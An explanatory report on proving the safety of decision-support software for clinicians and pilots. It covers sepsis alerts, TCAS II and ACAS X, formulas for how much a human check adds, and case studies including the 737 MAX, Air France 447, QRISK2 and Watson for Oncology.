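# Safety Assurance of AI Recommendations to Clinicians and Pilots

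## Decision support in the clinic and the cockpit

Decision support is software that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to flag patients who may be getting worse and to check prescriptions, and airliners use it to warn crews of terrain and other aircraft. The operator is the clinician or pilot who receives the advice. The software does not treat the patient or fly the aircraft, so its safety is hard to prove because any benefit or harm depends on what the operator does next.

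Sepsis alerts are a typical example of clinical decision support. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage the organs, is the third leading cause of death in US hospitals, according to *Beyond the Alert* (Biesack, 2026). Hospitals in north-west London used an alert that identified at-risk patients from live electronic records and prompted staff to assess them. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* summarises an evaluation in which flagged patients had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. A doctor or nurse still had to notice the alert, examine the patient and start the drugs.

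The cockpit example is the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. It works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort, and produces two kinds of message. A traffic advisory helps the pilots find the other aircraft by eye and warns them that a resolution advisory may follow. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Despite its name, pilots must follow it, as the trade magazine AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) points out. However, the pilot normally has to fly the manoeuvre, so it won't happen if the pilot doesn't act.

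In this arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, nothing is done until a person accepts or carries out the recommendation. Software that acts by itself may contain the same model. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarised a study by Nahass and colleagues of a hospital alert that summoned the rapid response team automatically, with no nurse deciding whether to call. The team still chose the treatment, so only the call was automated. Some Airbus autopilots can likewise fly a resolution advisory without the pilot touching the controls. Decision support differs from automation in who carries out the next step, and a hospital or airline can change that without changing the algorithm.

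### From data to outcome

Both examples have the same five stages: input data, model, recommendation, operator's response, and outcome. A failure at any stage can undo good work at the others.

TCAS II takes its input from transponders, the radio devices that reply to a signal with an aircraft's identity and altitude. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder has stopped. Two aircraft fitted with TCAS II collided over Brazil in 2006 for this reason, and 154 people died. TCAS II uses transponder replies to calculate the time until closest approach, dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots are 40 seconds from closest approach.

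The wording of a recommendation can cause errors by itself. An earlier version of TCAS II announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 cases in French airspace over two years in which pilots did the opposite, although the data and the model were correct. The current version announces "Level off, level off" instead.

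A sepsis alert model turns the patient's record into a score, and a recommendation appears on a clinician's screen. The patient's survival then depends on how staff respond. Libnanews' *À l'hôpital, une alerte IA ne suffit pas pour repérer le sepsis* (2026), reporting on two studies of such alerts, concluded that local validation, tracking of false alarms and the clinical response matter as much as the model.

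### Four kinds of software

The model in the middle of the chain can be one of four different types, and the evidence needed to show that it is safe depends on the type.

**Fixed rules** are conditions that engineers or clinicians write by hand. A simple sepsis rule might trigger an alert when temperature, heart rate and breathing rate all cross set limits. TCAS II uses a much larger set of rules, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its core in simplified form. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance against thresholds. If the aircraft will pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning after an assumed five-second delay for the pilot, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the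 weakest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation. In the paper's example, which requires 400 feet, "do not climb" is too weak and a descent at 2,500 feet per minute is more than necessary, so the system tells the pilot to descend at 1,500.

**Logic optimised from a mathematical model** replaces the rulebook with a table of numbers. This is the design of ACAS X, the family of systems that will succeed TCAS II. Its designers wrote down how aircraft are likely to move and how long pilots may take to respond, both as probabilities. They also set a price on each bad event: very high for a collision, small for issuing an instruction or reversing one. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of collision to find the expected cost of every available action in every situation. In flight the software does not know the exact situation, so it averages over the possibilities:

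expected cost of an action = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × cost of the action in it)

The software chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. As an invented example, suppose an intruder will pass either above or below, and that an instruction carries a penalty of 1 if it leads away from the intruder and 10 if it leads towards it, while waiting carries a penalty of 3. If the odds are 70 to 30 that the intruder will pass above, the expected penalty for descending is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so the software waits. At 90 to 10, it falls to 1.9, so the software issues an instruction to descend. The real table shows the same pattern of waiting when two aircraft are nearly level. People chose the probabilities and penalties, and anyone can inspect them, so The Air Current, an aviation news service, is slightly imprecise when it describes the tables as a product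 of machine learning.

**Models learned from data** get their logic from past cases. COMPOSER, the sepsis system at UC San Diego Health, continuously examines more than 150 variables for each patient, and no person specified how much each should count. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) describes a study of over 6,200 sepsis patients in which hospital deaths were 17% lower, in relative terms, when the hospital used COMPOSER. Other changes in care could account for part of the difference.

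Generative models can offer a diagnosis or a plan in free text. Their recommendations don't come from a fixed list, so they are hard to test exhaustively.

Clinics and cockpits both use decision support based on fixed rules. Hospitals also routinely use learned models, including generative models that draft notes, and some doctors ask generative models clinical questions, while cockpit advice on collisions still comes from the TCAS II rulebook. A 2025 European Union rule lets larger turbine-powered aeroplanes carry either the current TCAS II logic or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, but AIN found in June 2026 that nobody had deployed ACAS Xa. A product manager at the avionics maker ACSS expected deployment to take until 2035 to 2040 unless Congress forced faster adoption.

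Other cockpit products are closer to use. Honeywell Aerospace (2026) expected US certification of SURF-A, which warns pilots of traffic on the runway, to begin on several Boeing aircraft in the last quarter of 2026 and continue into 2027. AI that helps crews weigh their options is at the demonstration stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that one such aid, FOR-DEC AI, was a finalist in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Large language models were a research topic at the same event, and the agency's first rules for AI were still only a proposal.

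### What an assurance case contains

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a missed sepsis warning or an invalid climb instruction. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how often it can be expected. False sepsis alerts tend to be common and to cause only mild harm, such as an unnecessary blood sample. An instruction to climb into the path of another aircraft could kill everyone on both planes, so it has to be extremely rare.

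In this field, a system counts as safe if it is safe enough by a written comparison that others can check, even if it sometimes causes harm. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says in its introduction to TCAS II that the system will itself cause some critical near-collisions. In the system's safety study, the total number of critical near-collisions with TCAS was less than a tenth of what it would have been without it.

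Assurance is the planned production of evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. EASA (2026) wants the effort put into it to match both the risk and how much people will rely on the system's advice. For example, pilots must obey a collision-avoidance system's resolution advisories, so manufacturers certify these systems to a stricter standard than systems that only show traffic or warn of it. This makes them more expensive, and The Air Current puts their cost at ten or more times that of the simpler systems.

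An assurance case, or safety case, organizes the evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, which are statements that are true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claim. If the top claim is "this advice is safe in this use", a small case needs one supporting claim for each link in the chain.

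| Supporting claim | Evidence for a sepsis alert | Evidence for a resolution advisory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input data are accurate and arrive in time | Audits of late, missing and wrong entries in the record | Tests of transponder replies and tracking errors |
| The model is accurate enough in this setting | Missed cases and false alerts, counted at this hospital | Millions of simulated encounters |
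| The recommendation is clear and reaches the right person | Trials of where the alert appears and who sees it | Simulator trials of displays and spoken commands |
| The operator responds correctly and in time | Records of which alerts led to an examination, how soon, and which ones staff rightly dismissed | Flight recordings of how fast, and in which direction, pilots manoeuvred |
| The response leads to better outcomes | Deaths and treatment times, against care without the alert | Near-collisions prevented, minus those the advice caused |

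The important qualifier "in this use" refers to the operational domain, the stated conditions under which people designed and tested the system to work. TCAS II, for example, gives no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet above the ground. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew had received a traffic advisory some 19 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory. Investigators found that the system had worked as intended.

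The claim about the operator's response is the only one that tests of the software alone cannot support. TCAS's developers seem to have understood this early. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, which tested the data, the model and the recommendations. In 1987 it flew another 1,200 hours with the displays visible and the pilots free to act on them, which made it possible to test their response as well.

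The numbers for that branch are also the least certain. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft have it and both crews respond. The estimate depends heavily on the crews responding, but according to FAA figures in The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend.

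The branch also means different things in the two columns. The case relies on the pilot to carry out the instruction quickly and accurately, but not to catch a bad one. A clinician is supposed to act on correct alerts and reject wrong ones, although people tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions (automation bias). A developer who writes "a doctor reviews every alert" in this branch has described a procedure but has not yet supplied evidence, and EASA says explicitly that merely placing a human in the loop is not enough.

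### How the two workplaces differ

The most obvious difference is how much time the operator has to respond. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude (FAA, 2012), and the TCAS II logic allows five of those seconds for the pilot to react. Such advice is time-critical, and the pilot has to act before there is any chance to examine its basis. The London evaluation counted antibiotics given within an hour, which is short for a busy ward but long enough to go and see the patient.

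Procedures differ almost as much between the cockpit and the clinic. Four manufacturers sell TCAS II, and all use the same collision-avoidance logic. When two equipped aircraft risk colliding, their computers coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends, which works only if both crews follow the instructions. A sepsis alert starts an assessment, but the next steps vary between hospitals. Biesack argues that sepsis outcomes depend largely on whether the hospital has organised a response to follow detection.

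Because procedures are common, crews can all learn the same small set of spoken commands and the manoeuvre for each. The designers of ACAS Xa kept its behaviour close to that of TCAS II, including the altitude below which it gives no instructions, so that crews would have little to relearn. Hospital staff have no equivalent shared drill for an alert that their own hospital bought or built.

Patients are also harder to describe than aircraft encounters. For a vertical instruction, ACAS X describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. COMPOSER needs more than 150 quantities, and two patients with the same readings may still have different illnesses. Sepsis is also harder to establish than a collision. Recorded sepsis cases in Massachusetts more than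 tripled in a decade, and it is unclear how much of the increase is due to sicker patients and how much to changes in record-keeping.

A mid-air collision can kill everyone on two aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, which is one every eight or nine years at today's traffic of some 75 million hours a year. Collisions are too rare to show whether a new system is safe, so aviation relies heavily on simulation. A missed sepsis alert harms one patient at a time, but the same faulty model may miss many patients in many hospitals. Those cases are frequent enough to count, but they are easy to overlook because each one looks like an ordinary death from infection and is seldom investigated.

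## How much safety a human check adds

Safety engineers treat the operator as a barrier between a wrong recommendation and the harm it could cause. A barrier is worth the errors it stops minus the errors it adds. For a person who checks advice, four probabilities give a rough estimate:

- *e*: the chance that the advice is wrong
- *a*: the chance that the operator accepts wrong advice
- *r*: the chance that the operator rejects correct advice
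- *h*: the chance that the operator errs when deciding alone

Rejecting advice here means setting it aside and deciding as if it had never appeared. If the advice is wrong, the case ends badly when the operator accepts it, or rejects it and then errs anyway. If the advice is correct, the case ends badly only when the operator rejects it and then errs. Adding these up gives:

final error = e[a + (1 − a)h] + (1 − e)rh

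As an invented example, suppose that software is wrong in 5% of cases, and that a doctor accepts 60% of its wrong advice, rejects 10% of its correct advice, and errs in 20% of cases when working alone. In 1,000 cases, the software is wrong 50 times. The doctor accepts 30 of those wrong recommendations, rejects the other 20, and gets 4 of those 20 cases wrong. The doctor also rejects 95 of the 950 correct recommendations and gets 19 of those cases wrong. The total is 53 errors, slightly more than the 50 the software would have made by itself. If the doctor accepts only 20% of the wrong advice, the total falls to 37. The doctor's check reduces errors only if the doctor accepts less than 52.5% of the wrong advice.

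A doctor working alone would make 200 errors, far more than a doctor using the software makes in either version. A hospital that compares aided doctors with unaided ones will correctly conclude that the software helps, but it won't learn from that comparison whether the doctor's review makes the software any safer.

Rearranging the formula shows how selective the operator has to be. The check reduces errors only if:

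(1 − a) / r > [h / (1 − h)] ÷ [e / (1 − e)]

The left side is how many times as often the operator rejects wrong advice as correct advice. The right side is the operator's odds of error divided by the software's, which is 4.75 in the example. A doctor who accepts 60% of wrong advice rejects it 4 times as often as correct advice, which is less than the 4.75 required. If the doctor accepts only 20% of wrong advice, the ratio rises to 8, which is enough.

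As the software improves, the doctor needs a higher ratio for the check to reduce errors. If the advice were wrong in only 1% of cases, the doctor would need a ratio of about 25, which is impossible while r stays at 0.1. Even a doctor who rejected every wrong recommendation would raise the error rate from 0.010 to about 0.022. A human check that reduces errors can therefore start to increase them after a software update, even if the doctor's performance hasn't changed.

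The formula counts all errors equally, but in practice some are more serious than others. In the first version of the example, the doctor removes 16 errors and adds 19. If the 16 were fatal overdoses and the 19 were short delays, the hospital should keep the check. A rule that requires operators to follow the system's instructions, like the one for resolution advisories, aims at a = 1 and r = 0. The final error is then e, so the pilots add no protection against a wrong instruction, and the designers alone have to make e small enough.

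### When the same cases defeat both

So far the doctor's error rate has been the same whether the software was right or wrong. But a patient with unusual symptoms may be hard for both. Suppose the doctor still errs in 20% of all cases, but in 60% of the cases the software gets wrong and about 18% of the rest.

| Doctor's own errors | Final error if a = 0.6 | Final error if a = 0.2 | Break-even a |
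| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% on every kind of case | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.525 |
| 60% where the software is wrong, 18% elsewhere | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.15 |

Now even the more sceptical doctor does slightly worse than the software alone. Rejecting wrong advice helps little if the doctor's own answer is usually wrong too.

It doesn't take a strong correlation to cause this. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this expression for the chance that both parties err on the same case, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

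chance that both err = eh + ρ√[e(1 − e)h(1 − h)]

If their errors were independent, the doctor and the software in the example would both be wrong in 1% of cases. In the second row of the table, they are both wrong in 3%, a correlation of only about 0.23. Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on ρ above which no rule that weights two answers by each party's confidence can beat the better party. Their simple formula for the limit holds only when both parties are close to guessing, so it can't be used for software that is right 95% of the time. The theory also doesn't cover discussions in which a person and a system reach a new answer together.

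There are good reasons to expect some correlation between a model's errors and those of the clinician checking it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee had given a reason to expect this in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones. Language models may also pick up clinicians' habits of thought from the medical text used to train them. The overlap can grow further when one sees the other's answer. In 58 sampled cases from a randomised trial, a model that answered after the clinician gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

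Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, directly measured how often AI misses the same cancers as radiologists. They studied 729 breast cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each examination independently. Both radiologists had missed about a quarter of these cancers on an earlier examination, although a later panel could see them there. The better of two AI models failed on 17% of these missed cancers and on about 10% of the others. It therefore failed more often on cancers the radiologists had missed, but still found most of them. These figures cover only cancers, so they leave out the false alarms that an extra reader would add.

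Other results are mixed. A 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another, so a doctor may be a better check on a model than a second model is. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reported smaller gains from AI help on a task where the software's errors were more closely correlated with people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models did not meet its conditions for a gain on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

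Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often clinicians and a language model err on the same cases before it adopts the model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases unaided, the model would diagnose the same cases, and reviewers would record who got each one wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71%. The clinician errs on 20% of the cases that the model gets wrong and on less than 9% of the rest.

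One suggested rule would reject a model if, for example, it and the clinician were both wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as expected from independent errors. This test needs many cases. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. No hospital is known to have published this breakdown of errors for a language model on its own cases.

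### What experiments find

Few experiments report a, r and the overlap separately, but many report the final error that results from them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

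The researchers put all the results on one scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two parties working alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. The first version of the invented example shows the same pattern, since the doctor did much better with the software than without it, but the two together did slightly worse than the software alone.

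Results varied widely around the average. Combining people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The combination produced a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on open-ended creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

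One experiment in the set shows the contrast between tasks using the same interface and participant pool. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. The inequality above gives a second reason for the difference. If errors were independent, participants judging hotel reviews had to reject wrong predictions more than 2.2 times as often as correct ones to improve on the software. For birds, the required ratio was below 1 because people made fewer errors than the software.

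Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI studies, which AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers and found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies, not a test of dividing the work this way.

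Neither average transfers directly to a hospital or a cockpit. Many participants in the earlier set were students or paid online workers, and *AutoAnalysis* excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, which rules out TCAS II and many hospital alerts. Both averages also reflect ordinary errors, whereas a safety case may depend on a few rare, catastrophic ones. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a human could be worth including to guard against those errors alone, even if this lowers average accuracy somewhat.

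There is less evidence from medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Combined scores for diagnosis and management were about 5 percentage points higher with the model, but only two studies contributed to that figure, and the predicted effect in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than it did. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 cancer imaging studies. With AI help, clinicians found 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of cancer-free cases instead of 82%. According to the review, however, the overall improvement was not statistically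 significant.

In an assurance case, the choice of comparison matters more than the exact effect sizes. There is fairly broad support for the claim that doctors do better with the software than without it. But where the software is better than the doctor, the average result counts against the claim that a doctor's review makes the software's advice safer. Those are also the cases where a hospital has most reason to buy the software.

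### How aviation and medicine credit the human

Early in a design, aircraft manufacturers have to decide how much to rely on the crew. They list the ways each function could fail and put each failure in one of five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be. Catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable, which the FAA equates with one in a billion flight hours. If the manufacturer assumes that pilots will notice a failure and deal with it, the failure may fall into a milder class, with weaker requirements for the equipment.

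The FAA accepts in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current circular on safety assessment (2024), that crew action can sometimes reduce the effects of a failure, but it does not accept crew action as a substitute for sound design. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should confirm that pilots can detect the problem and are physically able to correct it in time, and should consider what happens if they act late or do nothing.

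Medical device makers follow an international standard, ISO 14971, which sets an order of preference for reducing risk. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that makers should first try to make the device inherently safe, for example by designing it so that nobody can touch its high-voltage parts. If that isn't possible, they should add protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process. Warnings and instructions to the user come last. For software that recommends doses, a hard limit on the dose would be a protective measure, while a line in the manual telling doctors to check every dose would be an instruction.

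Manufacturers have disagreed about whether instructions count as risk reduction. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, says they do, and blames the dispute on misleading wording in a European annex to the standard's 2012 edition. Even if instructions count, relying on a doctor to review every recommendation earns less credit than a feature that works whether or not the doctor is paying attention.

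### The 737 MAX and the assumed response

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a safety assessment relies on a human response that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the controls itself instead of advising the pilots, so it was not decision support, and it was not AI. But Boeing counted on the pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake.

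The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

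Boeing classed unintended activation as "major", below hazardous and catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes the reasoning. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path, and would counter the movement at once. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them across all its models.

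Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but the test left out the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the sensor's false reading would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and would trigger messages that the two sets of speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had only the stabiliser movement to recognise.

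On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. All 189 people aboard died. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again for the rest of the flight.

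On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the flight data suggest that the crew also used the cutout switches, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. None of the three crews reacted as the assessment had assumed. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the actions of the pilots in the accidents.

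The crashes are also an example of correlated failure. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose, so the human check was weakest when it was needed. An assessment that multiplied the chance of a false activation by the pilots' average failure rate would not have accounted for this, just as the simple formula does not account for patients whose cases are hard for both doctor and software.

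The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included reassessing the MAX and other airliners, taking into account all the alerts that a failure could produce, and developing proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) found that there was still no guidance on how to validate such assumptions in a hazard assessment. It called for tests of response time, workload and errors in a representative set of pilots, with other cockpit systems running. GAMA (2024) later published a method for predicting crew errors whose first step is to define the assumptions.

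## How the advice itself goes wrong

The formula for a human check used a single number, *e*, for the chance that the advice is wrong. But advice goes wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects how likely the operator is to notice. A nurse will probably question an alert based on a body temperature of 13°C, but has almost no chance of noticing that an alert failed to appear because the software was looking for a blood result under the wrong code.

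The table lists seven kinds of fault, with an invented example of how each could affect a sepsis alert.

| Fault | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Bad input | A blood-pressure cuff slips and sends readings that are too high |
| Coding or mapping error | The software looks for white-cell counts under a code that the laboratory no longer uses |
| Unrepresentative training data | The model learned from adults at one teaching hospital, and patients elsewhere are different |
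| Poorly chosen target | The model predicts whom doctors will treat for sepsis, which is not the same as who has it |
| Commercial influence | The maker of a blood test pays for the alert to recommend that test |
| Use outside the operational domain | A ward uses the alert on newborns, although the developer tested it only on adults |
| Invented content | A generative model mentions a positive blood culture that no laboratory reported |

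One incident can involve several of these faults, and a mistake in one system can become the bad input of the next.

### Bad input on Air France 447

Flight directors continuously advise pilots on where to point the aircraft. Each pilot's main display shows two crossbars, one for pitch and one for bank. A pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol lined up with them will follow the path set in the flight computers. When the autopilot is off, the crossbars are decision support, because the aircraft follows them only if a pilot moves the controls.

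On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand at high altitude. Neither had in-flight training for this. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

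The pilots would have had to press a button to bring back the autopilot or the automatic thrust. The flight directors stayed engaged, so their crossbars disappeared when the computers rejected the data, then reappeared with different guidance without any action by the crew. BEA had to recalculate the crossbars' positions because the flight recorder had not stored them.

At first the crossbars directed the pilots to the cruising altitude. Twenty-one seconds after the autopilot disconnected, they were directing a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing because the copilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. They disappeared again, then returned 42 seconds after the disconnection, showing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and stayed on the display for almost a minute. The stall warning sounded four seconds into that period. A wing stalls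 when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the crossbars directed the pilots to raise it slightly.

By then the ice had cleared from the probe that supplied the flight directors, so their airspeed data was valid again and would have passed a quality check. But the goal was still wrong, because the computers were calculating how to achieve a climb that neither pilot had chosen.

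The change of goal appeared only in the small text that shows which mode is active, and a pilot struggling to control an aircraft is unlikely to read it. The crossbars are green and sit in the centre of the display. BEA thought that their disappearance and return made them more credible, since pilots could take their presence to mean that the guidance was valid. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight directors off. The copilots noticed the loss of their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. Several computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but they displayed only the consequences for their own functions, not the cause.

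How much the flight director crossbars contributed is unclear. BEA thought the copilot had probably tried to follow them, but it could not be sure the crew had followed them, and the copilot on average held the nose slightly above the position they indicated. BEA listed the crossbars among the possible reasons the crew did not respond to the stall warning, along with too little exposure to stalls in training, brief earlier warnings that could have seemed false, and possible confusion with flying too fast. It asked the European regulator to review whether pilots should have to re-engage the flight directors themselves. It also wanted the crossbars either to disappear or to give suitable guidance once a stall warning sounds.

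### A coding error in QRISK2

Unlike the Air France pilots, who had conflicting readings in front of them, British general practitioners (GPs) who used the QRISK2 calculator saw one plausible number.

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. ClinRisk developed it, and the software firm TPP built it into SystmOne, a system for GP records. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different coding schemes for diagnoses, so the calculator could fill itself in from a patient's record only if someone had matched the two schemes correctly. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's account that the tool had lacked some codes before TPP integrated it, and that mistakes in the matching then made the problem worse.

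The formula was sound. Geddes explained in NHS England's letter to the affected practices (*In full*) that the coding error did not affect a score if the doctor had cleared the form and typed in the details by hand. The online version of the calculator was also unaffected. But automatic filling is meant to save typing, so GPs had little reason to enter everything again. A wrong score would not have looked odd either, because no doctor can tell a 9% risk from an 11% risk by intuition. The errors may have gone back to 2009, and TPP identified them only in April 2016.

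Whether an error mattered depended on how close the patient's score was to the threshold for treatment. National guidance in 2016 recommended offering cholesterol-lowering statins to people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or unsuitable. An error of two percentage points could remove the recommendation for someone whose correct score was 11%, but would not change it for someone at 30%. Early tests suggested that the average gap between the old and new scores was fairly small, so a developer who tested only the average error might have found it acceptable. NHS England saw the main danger in patients whose scores had crossed a treatment threshold.

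TPP estimated that the fault had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. MHRA (2016), the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that some scores could have been too high or too low, and judged the overall risk low. Neither organisation publicly attributed a particular heart attack or stroke to a wrong score.

Such a link would have been hard to establish anyway. The recalculated scores used each patient's current data, so a rise could reflect several years of ageing or a new illness as well as the original error. For patients already on statins, the drug had also lowered their cholesterol and therefore their score. In the letter from Geddes, the clinical directors advised telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and letting them choose between staying on the drug and a trial without it.

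### Unrepresentative training data

QRISK2 applied a good formula to incorrect data. The problem with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, came from the cases used to train it.

In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained slides by Andrew Norden, a former deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, who had collected customers' criticisms of Watson. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports STAT's finding that one or two doctors had trained the system on a small number of made-up cases that engineers had put together. IBM had chosen that number without statistical advice. According to STAT's summary in KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides attributed the bad recommendations largely to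 this training.

A model needs many cases from many doctors to learn what the evidence supports, because with examples from only one or two doctors it can't distinguish the evidence from their habits. In one of Norden's examples, the system recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, even though the drug carried the strongest kind of US safety warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

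Unlike with QRISK2, the operators noticed the problem here. Some of the recommendations conflicted with national guidelines, and a cancer specialist can check a recommended drug against a guideline. A physician at Jupiter Hospital in Florida complained that the hospital couldn't use the product for most cases. IBM said that 230 hospitals around the world were using it.

The slides are good evidence that the software produced unsafe suggestions, but weak evidence that anyone was harmed. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that had helped train the system, said it believed the examples came from IBM's testing and that no actual patient had received the advice. IBM replied that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year and had learned from customers' feedback.

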